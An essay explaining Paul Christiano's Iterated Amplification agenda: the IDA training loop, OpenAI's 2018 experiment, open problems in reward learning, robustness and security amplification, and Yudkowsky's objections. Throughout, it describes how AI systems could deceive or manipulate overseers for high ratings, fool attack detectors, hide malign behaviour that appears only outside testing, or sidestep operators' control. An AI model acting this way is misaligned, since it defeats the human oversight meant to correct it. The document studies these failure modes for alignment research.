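# Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification sequence as an alignment research agenda

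## The problem the sequence posed and the training method it proposed

*Iterated Amplification* is a sequence of 23 posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on keeping AI systems under human direction. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, began it on 29 October 2018, and it ran until February 2019. Some of the posts were essays he had published on his blog years earlier. The sequence describes a way to train AI systems that are more capable than people but still try to do what people want. The method is also called iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. Christiano called it a research program rather than a worked-out solution, but he thought it was the most concrete framework then available for aligning powerful machine learning.

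After a preface, the posts fall into five parts. The first part states the problem in four posts, and the second gives the intuitions behind the method in four more. Christiano suspected that these intuitions might matter more than the method itself. The third part describes the training scheme from several angles, so that readers can pick the one they find clearest. Two of its posts are by other people. Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, summarised the whole scheme. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a founder of the non-profit research group Ought, wrote about "factored cognition", which means splitting a problem into pieces that people can solve separately. The last two parts, with nine posts between them, list the gaps in the scheme and suggest ways to fill them.

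### What "aligned" means in the sequence

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano called an AI aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Suppose an assistant goes to the shop to buy apples for H because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it was trying to get H what H wanted. Teaching it more about H would improve its help without making it more aligned.

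Under Christiano's definition, an aligned AI can misread an instruction, overlook a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI by accident. He accepted this because he thought a broader definition would include problems that were much less urgent and would probably need quite different techniques. He also admitted that the definition was extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a neural network. A network may not be trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded, just as most humans are not trying to maximise their reproductive fitness, even though evolution selected them for it. "What H wants" is even harder to define. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he called the same property "intent alignment", a term that makes the definition's narrow scope clearer.

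The narrow definition helps the method in practice because a person who works for H in good faith already satisfies it, even if they make mistakes. The method therefore has at least one aligned agent to start from.

### Prosaic AI and the need to compete

Christiano assumed that advanced AI might be "prosaic", meaning that developers could build it by scaling up known machine-learning methods, without any new insight into the nature of intelligence. In 2016 he put the chance of this at more than 10%. He argued that because prosaic AI would require no great discovery, researchers had no reason to wait for one that might make alignment easier. They could start at once with the methods they already had. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years, and AI that arrived that early was more likely to be prosaic.

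Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worked on AI risk since long before deep learning, thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that nobody should be confident of this, since showing that a problem has no solution means ruling out every possible one. If the pessimists were right, he wanted strong evidence, because the world would then have to rely on agreements to hold back AI development. The bet on prosaic AI looks much better now than it did in 2016, because the large language models of the following years came mostly from scaling.

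A safe method also had to be competitive, meaning that its systems should cost little more and perform little worse than unaligned ones. Christiano imagined automated companies trained through reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) to maximise profit. They would make cheaper goods than human firms but would also lobby and manipulate. Developers could agree to keep such systems weak enough to control, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few cheats might soon overtake everyone else. A safe method that works badly does not remove this incentive to cheat. In *Prize for probable problems*, he therefore set the long-term goal of finding, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned counterpart that works nearly as well.

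*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) describes a spectrum of ways to train an AI. At one end, the AI imitates a human expert, which keeps it within the range of known human behaviour and makes it safer, but also caps its ability. At the other end, the AI learns from the long-run consequences of its actions. It can discover strategies no human would think of, but its designers must specify what counts as a good consequence, and in practice they will specify a proxy. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and correlates with benefit to society. A system that maximises it hard enough may learn to deceive or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

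Some tasks lack even a good proxy. A person can label a photograph or judge whether a car is driving well, but nobody can reliably grade an AI's work on a proposed transit system or the security of a large computer network just by looking at it. Waiting ten years to see how the transit system turns out would give an accurate signal, but far too slowly for training. Christiano and his co-authors call such tasks "beyond human scale", and the method is an attempt to produce a training signal for them.

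### Approval, HCH and corrigibility

The method draws on three ideas from the second part of the sequence, one of which is the approval-directed agent. In Christiano's example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur pursues no outcome of his own, so he has no reason to take a step Hugh would reject on reflection, such as taking power away from Hugh. But Hugh cannot sensibly rate actions he does not understand, and there will be more of these as Arthur becomes more capable. Hugh is the overseer, the person whose judgments supply the training signal, so he needs help that grows with Arthur's abilities.

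HCH, short for the recursive name "Humans Consulting HCH", describes the most help the overseer could have. A person answers a question by putting subquestions to copies of the same arrangement, each of which is a person who can consult further copies, and so on down a tree of unlimited size. Nobody can build this, but Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treats it as the limit that the method approaches when the AI learns by imitating the amplified overseer. The abstraction separates the worry that HCH's answers would be bad from the worry that training will fail to approximate HCH. If HCH itself would give poor or dangerous answers, flawless engineering would only bring an AI closer to giving them.

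A corrigible AI helps its operators stay informed, correct mistakes and keep control. Christiano writes in *Universality and security amplification* that, for a system that communicates by text, this amounts to cooperating with the person at the other end by being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. Corrigibility differs from alignment because an AI that served someone's long-term values very effectively might temporarily push that person aside to work faster, which would make it aligned in a sense but not corrigible. Christiano hoped that a sufficiently corrigible agent would help its operators notice and repair its remaining faults, so that small errors would shrink over time, but he offered this as an intuition and did not prove it.

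### The training loop

Christiano and his co-authors write X for the agent in training and H for the human expert. Amplify^H(X) is the team that H forms with several copies of X. One round of training goes like this:

1. H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number of subquestions.
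3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A to the original question. Steps 1 to 3 are the amplification.
4. The designers train X to predict A from Q directly, without any helpers. This is the distillation.

The improved X then joins the team for the next round. Cotra writes the procedure as one repeated line of pseudocode, A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)), where A is the agent.

To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, H might ask which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. H can divide the question about cost further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and give those parts to more copies of X. When combining the answers, H decides how much a shorter journey is worth against a higher price. X therefore learns H's values in the same training that makes it more competent, without anyone writing them down as a separate objective.

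At first X answers at random, so H works alone and X learns to copy the simple answers H can give unaided. With X's help on these, H can answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. The gain in each round can be small. X can still learn from a team of ten copies that does only 10% better than one copy. The team can also be slow and wasteful, because the trained X answers directly, using whatever method it found in training, instead of reproducing the team's structure. This might make X efficient enough to compete, but it also means that X may not reason as the team did, which is one source of the problems discussed later in the sequence.

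A reader of Cotra's post calculated that if X starts out useless, H consults two copies in every round, and imitation is perfect, the agent does the work of 2^n − 1 people after n rounds. That is one person after the first round, three after the second, seven after the third, and more than a million after the twentieth.

The method depends on H's ability to split questions well. OpenAI's announcement of it, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), says that a person must be able to break a piece of the task into clear smaller components and do the smallest pieces directly. To defend a network, for instance, the person would consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. The smallest piece would be judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The principle has remained in use longer than the original scheme. Google DeepMind's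 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes a plan for "amplified oversight", which reduces questions too hard for people to supervise directly to ones they can hopefully supervise.

### Why the result might stay aligned

In the preface Christiano rested the method on a few key hopes:

- If the overseer is smarter than the agent in training, designers can safely use the overseer's judgment as the objective.
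- Reinforcement learning can work with very sparse feedback, so the overseer may be expensive to run.
- A team of aligned agents may be smarter than any of its members while remaining aligned.

Christiano hoped that sparse feedback would be enough because this would help keep the scheme competitive. In a discussion of the scheme, he explained that an overseer that uses ten times as many resources as the agent is practical if it evaluates fewer than one in ten of the agent's actions.

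Together, the hopes form an argument that resembles mathematical induction, which proves a starting case and then a step from each case to the next. The starting case is H, an aligned human. For the step, suppose the current agent is aligned. Then a team of H and several copies of that agent is also aligned, and smarter than the agent alone. The team's judgments are therefore a safe objective for training a successor, which comes out aligned and slightly more capable than the current agent. The successor joins the team, and the step applies again. The process never requires a weaker overseer to judge a stronger agent, the situation that makes ordinary human feedback fail on tasks beyond human scale.

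The difficulty lies in each round of amplification and distillation. In Cotra's restatement, both procedures must robustly preserve alignment. There must also be some threshold of general ability above which a person with enough assistants, memory and time can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, and at least some human experts must be above it. She thinks these properties are probably not sufficient even if they all hold. Preservation must be robust because the risk of losing alignment accumulates over rounds. If each round had an independent 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through a hundred rounds would be about 37%. This is why it mattered so much to Christiano that corrigible agents might correct their own drift. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had already disputed in May 2018 that aligned parts would add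 up to an aligned whole.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

The working system most similar to the method was AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go without any human games. Its neural network suggests promising moves for a given position. A search procedure uses these suggestions to explore how the game might continue, and picks better moves than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the outcome of the search, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated the process. In Cotra's terms, the search amplifies the network and the training distils the search. The process converges when the search picks the same moves as the network alone.

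AlphaGo Zero became far stronger than any human player in this way, so there was good reason to think that such a loop could greatly improve a system that started out weak. But Go has rules that determine who has won, so if the search went wrong, the program would lose games and the training would register the losses. Iterated amplification has no such check. Christiano and colleagues identify the lack of an external objective as the key difference between their method and similar ones. What counts as a good answer is only implicit in how H splits questions and combines the answers. If H has a bad habit in doing this, the agent learns it, and no final score exposes it. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that the loop is powerful but very weak evidence that it is safe. Even on power the analogy is loose, because Go search is a fixed, well-understood algorithm and a person delegating to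 assistants is not.

### The 2018 experiment

OpenAI could immediately test whether the loop could work at all without an external objective. Christiano and colleagues did so in October 2018, before the era of large language models, on five small algorithmic problems. Their network was a small Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and it read short strings of symbols instead of English. A hand-written program took the role of H.

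| Task | What X must answer | How the program splits the question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after k reshuffles | Do half the reshuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through other variables | Evaluate the two variables it depends on, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all strings that match a pattern | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |
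| Union find | The label of the group that a point belongs to | Find a point nearer to the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Find the first stop on the way and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

Permutation powering shows the method most clearly. A permutation σ reshuffles a set of items, sending each item x to the position σ(x). X has to compute σ^k(x), the position where x ends up after k reshufflings, for k up to 63. For k = 13, the program queries a copy of X for σ^6(x) and gets y, then queries it for σ^6(y) and gets z. It then looks up σ(z), which equals σ^13(x) because 6 + 6 + 1 = 13. The designers train X to give that result immediately. X learned the sixth power in the same way from queries about the third power, which the program can compute by itself with three lookups.

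Without a trained X, splitting the question saves no work, because computing the thirteenth power still takes 13 lookups. Distillation saves work by letting one step of reasoning build on many earlier ones, but errors build up in the same way. To get σ^13(x) right, the program needs two correct answers about σ^6, so if X were right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, the program would be right only about 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues observed that accuracy on harder questions lagged a little behind accuracy on the easier ones underneath, but X kept catching up as its training targets changed.

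They began each task with instances of size 8 and raised the size towards 64 whenever X reached 85% accuracy. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the correct answers by ordinary supervised learning. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, although X never saw a correct answer to the full problems. They had aimed to match supervised learning with less information, and they did so on these tasks.

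Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions. Amplification needed so few because a second network, H′, learned to imitate the program's decisions and then took over most of its work. This matters a great deal if the program stands in for a person whose time is expensive. But amplification used about twice as much computation per question, since the team had to produce each training answer before X could learn from it. Christiano and colleagues expected the figures to be much larger for realistic tasks, where imitating H might require a high-quality language model. They still thought that learning to split a problem would generally take fewer resources than learning to solve it.

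The experiment supports the limited claim that a network can learn from a team that includes copies of itself, with no external reward, and that the training process need not collapse. It provides little evidence about alignment, because a network that computes permutations has no operator whose wishes it could act against. The designers also chose the training questions so that every subquestion would come up often enough for X to learn it. In a realistic setting, someone would have to arrange that by hand.

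The largest omission from the experiments was human involvement. Christiano and colleagues wrote that, because the rules for splitting the questions were hand-coded, the results gave no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. They were optimistic because human organisations often outperform individuals, despite office politics and conflicting incentives that copies of X would not have. They left a convincing demonstration to future work. OpenAI said that it planned to bring real people into the training later, and Ought was already collecting evidence on how far people could get by splitting problems up.

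## The problems the sequence left open

Christiano's training loop needs three components that nobody knew how to build when he published it. He called them black boxes and considered what to put in them one of the most important open questions in AI alignment.

### Three slots and the criteria for filling them

The components of the agenda are reward learning, robustness and amplification. Reward learning turns an overseer's judgments into a signal that can train an agent. Robustness keeps the agent from becoming harmful on inputs unlike those it trained on. Distillation consists of these two, and amplification then provides the stronger overseer for the next round. Researchers can work on each component separately, because any technique that does its job can be used.

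Christiano argued that with all three in place, the final agent should be aligned and as capable as ordinary reinforcement learning could make it. Distillation produces an agent that can do anything the overseer can do, provided the learning algorithm can learn it. As long as the overseer is the limiting factor, another round of amplification raises the limit. The argument fails if amplification cannot get past some level of ability.

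Christiano also estimated how much extra computation the scheme would need. Suppose robust training takes 10% more computation than ordinary training, the overseer judges one action in 10,000, and each judgment takes as much computation as 1,000 actions. The overhead is then 10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%, a figure he would have been happy with. Training a new agent in every round could take far more. Developers could instead train a single agent continuously and let it assist its own overseer, but then it might learn to manipulate the overseer's judgments. If the manipulated judgments reward manipulation, training would not correct it.

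Christiano wanted solutions that were secure, competitive and scalable. A secure solution works even if conditions are as bad as an adversary could make them, and its designers can justify it by argument as well as by testing. For a solution to be competitive, the share of resources that goes to alignment should fall towards zero as systems grow stronger. A scalable solution keeps working when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful, which probably rules out hand-written reward functions. He set these high standards because he thought it was too easy to decide, given an uncertain future, that an imperfect method would probably be good enough.

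One reader objected that researchers might spend years on robustness and find neither a solution nor a reason why none exists, while the systems people built turned out to be robust enough anyway. Christiano argued for the strict criteria on the grounds that a clearly understood obstacle would help guide less ambitious research. That only partly answers the objection, because researchers might never reach a clear understanding of the obstacle.

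### Reward learning

Christiano, following the researcher Daniel Dewey, used the name "reward engineering problem" for the problem of setting rewards so that an agent gets the most reward by behaving well. In his version, an agent A acts, and a smarter overseer H gives the record of A's behaviour a reward between 0 and 1. H may take a long time over each judgment.

H has to be smarter than A because A learns to predict H's ratings. When H is the better judge of what makes an action good, A's best estimate of the rating is also its best estimate of the action's real worth. But if A is the better judge, it can find actions that H will rate highly and later regret.

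H could instead demonstrate the task for A to imitate, but this can fail when A is less capable than H. Suppose H stacks blocks quickly and 99% of H's towers stay up, while A's quick towers always fall because A is clumsier. A should work slowly, but H never does, so A has no slow example to copy. Inferring H's goals from H's behaviour has a similar problem, because fast, nearly perfect towers are little evidence of how much speed H would give up for quality.

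Direct rating can fail even when H is smarter than A. Suppose A has to paint an original picture and instead copies an existing one with a few changes. A needed to look at only one picture, but H might have to compare the result with every picture in existence to catch the copying. Informed oversight is the problem of enabling H to work out everything A knows about how good its action is. This does not require H to understand A completely. Christiano thought that a linear regression, for instance, probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, although the user would find it much harder to design the same model by hand.

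If A looked up the picture while painting, its designers can show H what it looked at, but if A memorised the picture during training, the copy is somewhere in the network's weights and there is no such record. Designers could train A to explain its actions, but this conflicts with training it to get a high rating, because a helpful explanation will sometimes lower that rating.

A reader asked Christiano why H could not give a low rating to any action it did not understand. He answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent barred from using them will lose to agents that are free to do so. But if H approves an action because similar ones have worked before, H may be rewarding the wrong thing. For example, a network-defence agent might find a measure that fools the attack detector without stopping any attacks. This can happen without any intent to deceive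 on A's part, because training favours whatever scores well, including a harmless-looking line of thought that happens to trigger a flaw in H's evaluation. Yudkowsky's "X-and-only-X" problem is a related worry that training for a wanted behaviour also produces unwanted behaviour.

Christiano distinguished these problems from six others that he considered relatively straightforward. One of the six is that the overseer has to predict an action's long-term consequences as well as evaluate them, so the agent can have no more foresight than the overseer.

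Human ratings are also inconsistent. If an overseer tried to estimate how a cup of coffee affects Alice's life by rating her next year with and without it, the errors in the two ratings would far exceed the difference between them. Christiano proposed that the overseer instead directly compare two actions, each suggested by a different agent, with one agent gaining what the other loses. Once neither agent can improve its position, neither is suggesting an action clearly worse than an alternative it could find.

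Comparisons need a unit, and the choice of unit affects how an agent behaves when it is unsure what its overseer values. Suppose the unit is a dollar and there is a small chance that the overseer will decide money is worthless. If money were worthless, every decision would be worth an enormous number of dollars, so the agent would base its choices almost entirely on this unlikely possibility. Christiano suggested using a basket whose value is steadier, such as a minute of the user's time plus a small fraction of a day's income.

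### Capability amplification

Amplification uses a policy, a rule for choosing an agent's actions from its observations, to build a better policy. Christiano imagined a policy A that runs in one second and an amplified version, A⁺, that can run for a day and call A as many times as needed.

In his example, A cannot determine whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, but it can give the amount of each that dissolves in a litre, which is 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. A has the facts but cannot combine them, so H compares the two figures.

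A policy C is reachable from A if a chain of intermediate policies B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ connects them, with each policy no better than the amplification of the one before:

A⁺ ⪰ B₁, B₁⁺ ⪰ B₂, …, Bₙ⁺ ⪰ C

Here ⪰ means "at least as good as", and the trained model must be able to run every policy in the chain efficiently. The chain can start from a policy that does nothing, whose amplification is H working alone. Ideally, every policy a model could run would be reachable from there. An obstruction is a division of the policies into a lower and an upper group such that amplifying a policy in the lower group never produces anything as good as any policy in the upper group.

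Christiano himself described a possible obstruction. Suppose H has never encountered calculus, works for a single day, and then hands over to a fresh copy with no memory of that day. The copies have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. No copy has time to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread over many copies, who must still write individual sentences that explain it correctly. He called this a hard problem and had no solution.

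Christiano could prove an obstruction exists in a more artificial case. Suppose H's brain encodes a function f that nobody can evaluate except by asking H. The function takes a string of bits, delivered one per second, and returns 0 or 1. If H works for N seconds at a time, no number of copies of H can find the value of f for a string of N + 1 bits, because no copy receives the whole string.

How much this matters depends on what f contains. If it contains random bits, nothing is lost. If it contains details of H's values, the loss is probably tolerable, because an agent that knows H wants to avoid disasters and stay in control can learn the details later. The loss is dangerous if f encodes something needed for accurate prediction, because a rival system that learned f directly from data would outperform the amplified one, and the method would no longer be competitive.

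Christiano's preferred design for amplification was meta-execution. Every agent in the team can create further agents and question them, and the team shares a memory for material too large to fit in a message. Messages contain pointers to this material, so an agent can ask whether the file [x] contains anything but random bytes without reading [x]. The agent it asks can read one part and delegate the rest. Agents can also run programs on the memory. A team can therefore work on a question as long as a book while each member sees only a small piece of it. This solves the problem of passing large objects between agents, but the agents still need to find a way to divide a subject such as general relativity into pieces that small.

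### Robustness

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. Christiano's example was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. An agent that learns from its mistakes in the world would have to cause this accident before it could learn to avoid it. Christiano therefore assumed that the designers have an oracle, such as a quality analyst, who can recognise a catastrophe in a written record. The analyst can judge invented records before the agent is put to use. Once the agent is in use, there is no time to consult anyone, and a single catastrophe counts as failure.

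If the designers could consult the oracle without limit, they could run the agent in every possible environment, add each catastrophe to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until none remained. With a competent learner this process would end, but there are too many environments to test. Even a sequence of 100 yes-or-no signals to the agent can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, more than 10³⁰.

Adversarial training replaces the full search with a second agent, B, which acts as the environment and earns a reward when A behaves catastrophically. Before each real episode, the two play practice games until A gets through N in a row without behaving catastrophically. Each time B wins, A trains on the result and the count restarts. The hope is that if B cannot provoke a catastrophe, the real world cannot either.

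The oracle must judge A's decisions and not just the outcomes because, as a reader pointed out, if the environment can do anything, some environments will produce a disaster whatever A does. If A is a powerful AI, the oracle must also be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than A and has a solution to informed oversight. Robustness therefore depends on progress in the other two parts of the agenda.

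By 2018 Christiano had narrowed the goal to preventing what he called malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to something actively bad. Honest mistakes do not count, even serious ones. He thought three techniques might prevent malign failures: adversarial training, verification and transparency.

Christiano's main doubt about adversarial training was that far more searching for failures can happen in the world than in any training process. If the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, a year of searching turns up about two dozen, and doubling the computation adds one more. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tried the technique on a language model that continued stories. A second model filtered the continuations and had to reject any in which someone got hurt. People used a software tool to help them find injuries the filter missed, and the filter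 was trained on what they found. The experimenters could set the filter very conservatively. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler, who led this work at the AI safety group Redwood Research, discussed it as part of catastrophe minimisation, which he treated as one half of alignment, with scalable oversight as the other. The task was much easier than the one Christiano had in mind, because anyone can read a few sentences and see whether a character is injured. The experiment therefore tested the search for failures but not the oracle that judges them.

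Verification aims to prove mathematically that no input makes the system misbehave. Such proofs are difficult for large networks, but the more basic problem is that nobody can formally specify "misbehave". Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification. If designers could obtain such a model for the first round of amplification, when the questions are simple, they could use verification to extend that trust to each later round. A sceptical reader replied that verification methods usually assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, while this one would be very slow to consult.

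Transparency means looking inside the network. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. After a few generations every human solves whatever problem it receives, so tests of behaviour reveal nothing wrong. If the aliens could read minds, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a way out. Christiano thought it was feasible to search a network for similar problems because training makes a part of the network intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. The part responsible for a malign failure should therefore be active during training, when researchers can study it.

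Training away a flaw found in this way is not necessarily safe, because repeated rounds of finding and correcting flaws may remove the failures researchers can understand and leave the ones they cannot. Christiano advised any team unsure of its methods to treat one such discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### Reliability and security amplification

Reliability amplification is meant to stop errors from building up over rounds of training. It uses redundancy, as engineers do when they run a calculation on several computers and compare the answers.

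Suppose three copies err independently with probability 0.1 and the majority decides. The majority errs if at least two copies do, which has probability 3(0.1)² − 2(0.1)³ = 0.028. The gain shrinks if the copies share a flaw. If each copy still errs 10% of the time, but half of those errors come from a flaw that makes all three err together, the majority errs about 5.8% of the time. If all the errors come from shared flaws, the majority errs as often as a single copy.

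Christiano's version is more complicated because open-ended tasks have many good answers. Three copies discuss a problem, each proposes an action, and each votes for every proposal it approves of. If two aligned copies can recognise each other's proposals as sound even slightly better than chance, the error rate falls. But if there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies cannot agree on which are good, voting does not help. Voting also fails if the misaligned copy is much cleverer than the others and can persuade them. Programmers now use a similar method with language models, in which several checkers vote on an output and the system regenerates it until enough of them approve.

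Voting takes time that the agents could have spent on the problem, so it costs some capability. Let each round of reliability amplification cut errors by a factor R and cost Δ in capability, and let each round of capability amplification multiply errors by R′ and gain Δ′. Alternating the two gives a net improvement if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, if both factors are 10, the gain in capability only has to exceed the loss. Christiano thought this condition was quite plausible but not certain.

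Voting among copies of H doesn't help when the input itself causes the failure, because an argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the team will persuade ten. Security amplification tries to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. *Universality and security amplification* proposes splitting each query until no individual sees a piece complex enough to contain an attack.

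Christiano measured the complexity of a query Q as k(Q) = −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person who makes up queries at random would produce Q. A subquery is simpler than its parent if many different parents could have led to it. "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu, so it reveals little about its parent. If each query has 16 subqueries, each subquery must discard about 5 bits of information about its parent.

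The scheme then needs the simplest pieces to be safe. Christiano estimated that one person could test about 200,000 queries a year and ten people two million. By trying to pick the more dangerous candidates, a team could check the equivalent of 100 million random queries. He would have been surprised if a careful overseer fell for any of those, but he would not have relied on the overseer withstanding 10³⁰.

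An overseer restricted to small inputs loses every skill that requires seeing a large input whole. If no translator may read a complete French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the team may know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss, provided that enough restricted overseers together could still reason their way to anything and learn to use human expertise from outside. It is uncertain whether they could, and the restriction makes the obstructions to amplification harder to overcome.

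Small questions that are each safe can also combine into an unsafe system. If one agent asks what the user wants and another asks which behaviour best serves those wants, together they produce a system that pursues its own estimate of the user's values and may not be corrigible. Christiano thought that avoiding this would require a much better understanding of which kinds of optimisation cause it.

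### What would count as failure

Reward learning would fail if there were no general way to give an overseer access to what the agent knows. Christiano acknowledged that delegation might be inherently limited in this way. Developers would then have to either forbid useful actions they could not understand, or reward actions for their results and risk hidden harm.

The decisive evidence against amplification would be a valuable skill that a network can learn through ordinary training but that no team can assemble from small steps. A few failed attempts to split a task would not prove that such a skill exists, because someone might later find a better split. Amplification would also fail if errors multiplied faster than voting could remove them, which Christiano said could well be fatal to the whole strategy.

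A robustness failure is the hardest to detect in time, because a system with one undiscovered malign response looks the same in testing as a system with none. Christiano considered robustness the largest technical uncertainty in the scheme, and wrote that if nobody could solve it, there would be serious doubt about whether aligned machine learning was feasible. In 2017 he gave the basic strategy perhaps as much as a 50% chance of eventually working for model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns what to do without an explicit model of the world. Systems that plan extensively with such a model would need a separate solution.

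## Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Yudkowsky wrote his challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal in March 2018, more than seven months before the sequence began. He was responding to earlier posts on the same method and to conversations with Christiano, and he published them with Christiano's replies between his paragraphs.

Yudkowsky thought the proposal left too much open. When he raised a difficulty, Christiano could often answer it by changing some feature of the scheme, such as how closely the AI must imitate people, but Yudkowsky thought each change made another difficulty worse. He could not see a single consistent version in which everything worked. He also warned that his objections might rest on a misunderstanding of the proposal.

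### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

The inductive argument for the method requires a team of aligned agents to be aligned as a team. Yudkowsky pointed out that a whole need not share the properties of its parts. He used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies by following written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person does not. But if the room orders food at a restaurant, the person cannot make the order reflect their own taste, because they don't know what the characters mean. Likewise, good people who carry out a computer program by hand do not make the program good. Even if they are free to depart from the rules, they cannot tell which departures would help.

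Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a team of people who each live for a single day and route messages to one another, with nobody holding the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He imagined workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, and thought that together they could not invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without computing every second derivative. He chose this example because, although a second derivative can be explained as acceleration, he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design. He could see such workers succeeding only by blindly executing a smarter program, and then their good intentions would not affect what the program did. The example resembles the general relativity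 textbook that Christiano described as a hard problem for his own scheme.

Yudkowsky also considered having the team run a search for whatever its members approve of most. He expected that a search much smarter than the members would find ways to manipulate them.

Christiano replied that he had never relied on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment results from specific optimization pressures. He planned to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still run a harmful search between them, and that this would leave the project with the problem it started with. He thought the real disagreement was about whether people can split up cognitive work, and he wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which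 he and Yudkowsky expected different results and testing them.

Yudkowsky's objection succeeds against the simple version of the induction, which Christiano did not defend. The replacement is harder to refute but also harder to apply, since nobody could say exactly which optimization is harmful. Christiano listed this among the unsolved difficulties. His proposed experiments would settle only part of the dispute. If a team of one-day workers failed at a task, that would be evidence against the method, but success would not show whether the workers had understood and steered the work or had run a program that none of them understood.

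Yudkowsky also doubted that thinking for longer always helps. Suppose a network plays Go somewhat better the more steps it runs for, and designers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps and continue from there. If the original network stops improving at some point, the shortcut only reaches the same final answer sooner, and no outside score shows that the answer is wrong. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people, even with only a short time each, to converge on good enough answers eventually. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, but objected that the copies had to be short-lived, because if each one worked for a month, there would be too few examples to train on.

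### The "X-and-only-X" problem

Suppose developers want an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run any candidate program, check that it solves cubes, count its moves, and reward the AI accordingly. But the program might also modulate the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Developers can easily test that an output does X, but it is much harder to test that the AI optimized it for X alone.

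The problem gives careless developers an advantage. They can turn the test for X into a reward and start training, while careful developers have to solve new problems before they can trust the result. Yudkowsky thought difficulties of this kind could easily add up to two extra years of work.

What interested him most in Christiano's approach was that exact imitation would avoid the problem completely. An exact copy of a trustworthy person has the same properties as that person and no others. With an inexact copy, everything depends on how it is inexact:

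- If the copy behaves exactly like Christiano except that it is 5 IQ points less intelligent, it is very unlikely to hide a phone transmitter in a puzzle solver.
- If its outputs are only close to his by some numerical measure, a clever adversary can probably find small changes that do great harm.
- If people merely cannot distinguish it from a human, it may have any harmful property that people cannot detect.

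Christiano agreed that exact imitation would work but thought it was implausible and had never intended to rely on it. He also described the cause a little differently, saying that training optimizes the agent only for X but may produce an agent that itself optimizes for Y. He meant to use informed oversight to catch harmful side effects, and techniques for worst-case performance to find or rule out situations in which an agent would behave badly. He considered both problems hard but saw no reason yet for extreme pessimism about either. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible.

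Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed about the problem and about the only clean way to avoid it. Christiano's reply shows that his scheme does not need exact imitation, but it makes the scheme depend on two components that did not exist.

### Whether the imitator is already dangerous

Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly generally takes more ability than outperforming them. Building a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play a scholar could not distinguish from his. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that imitated people perfectly would need all their abilities in addition to its own, and Yudkowsky thought it would have to be a superintelligence.

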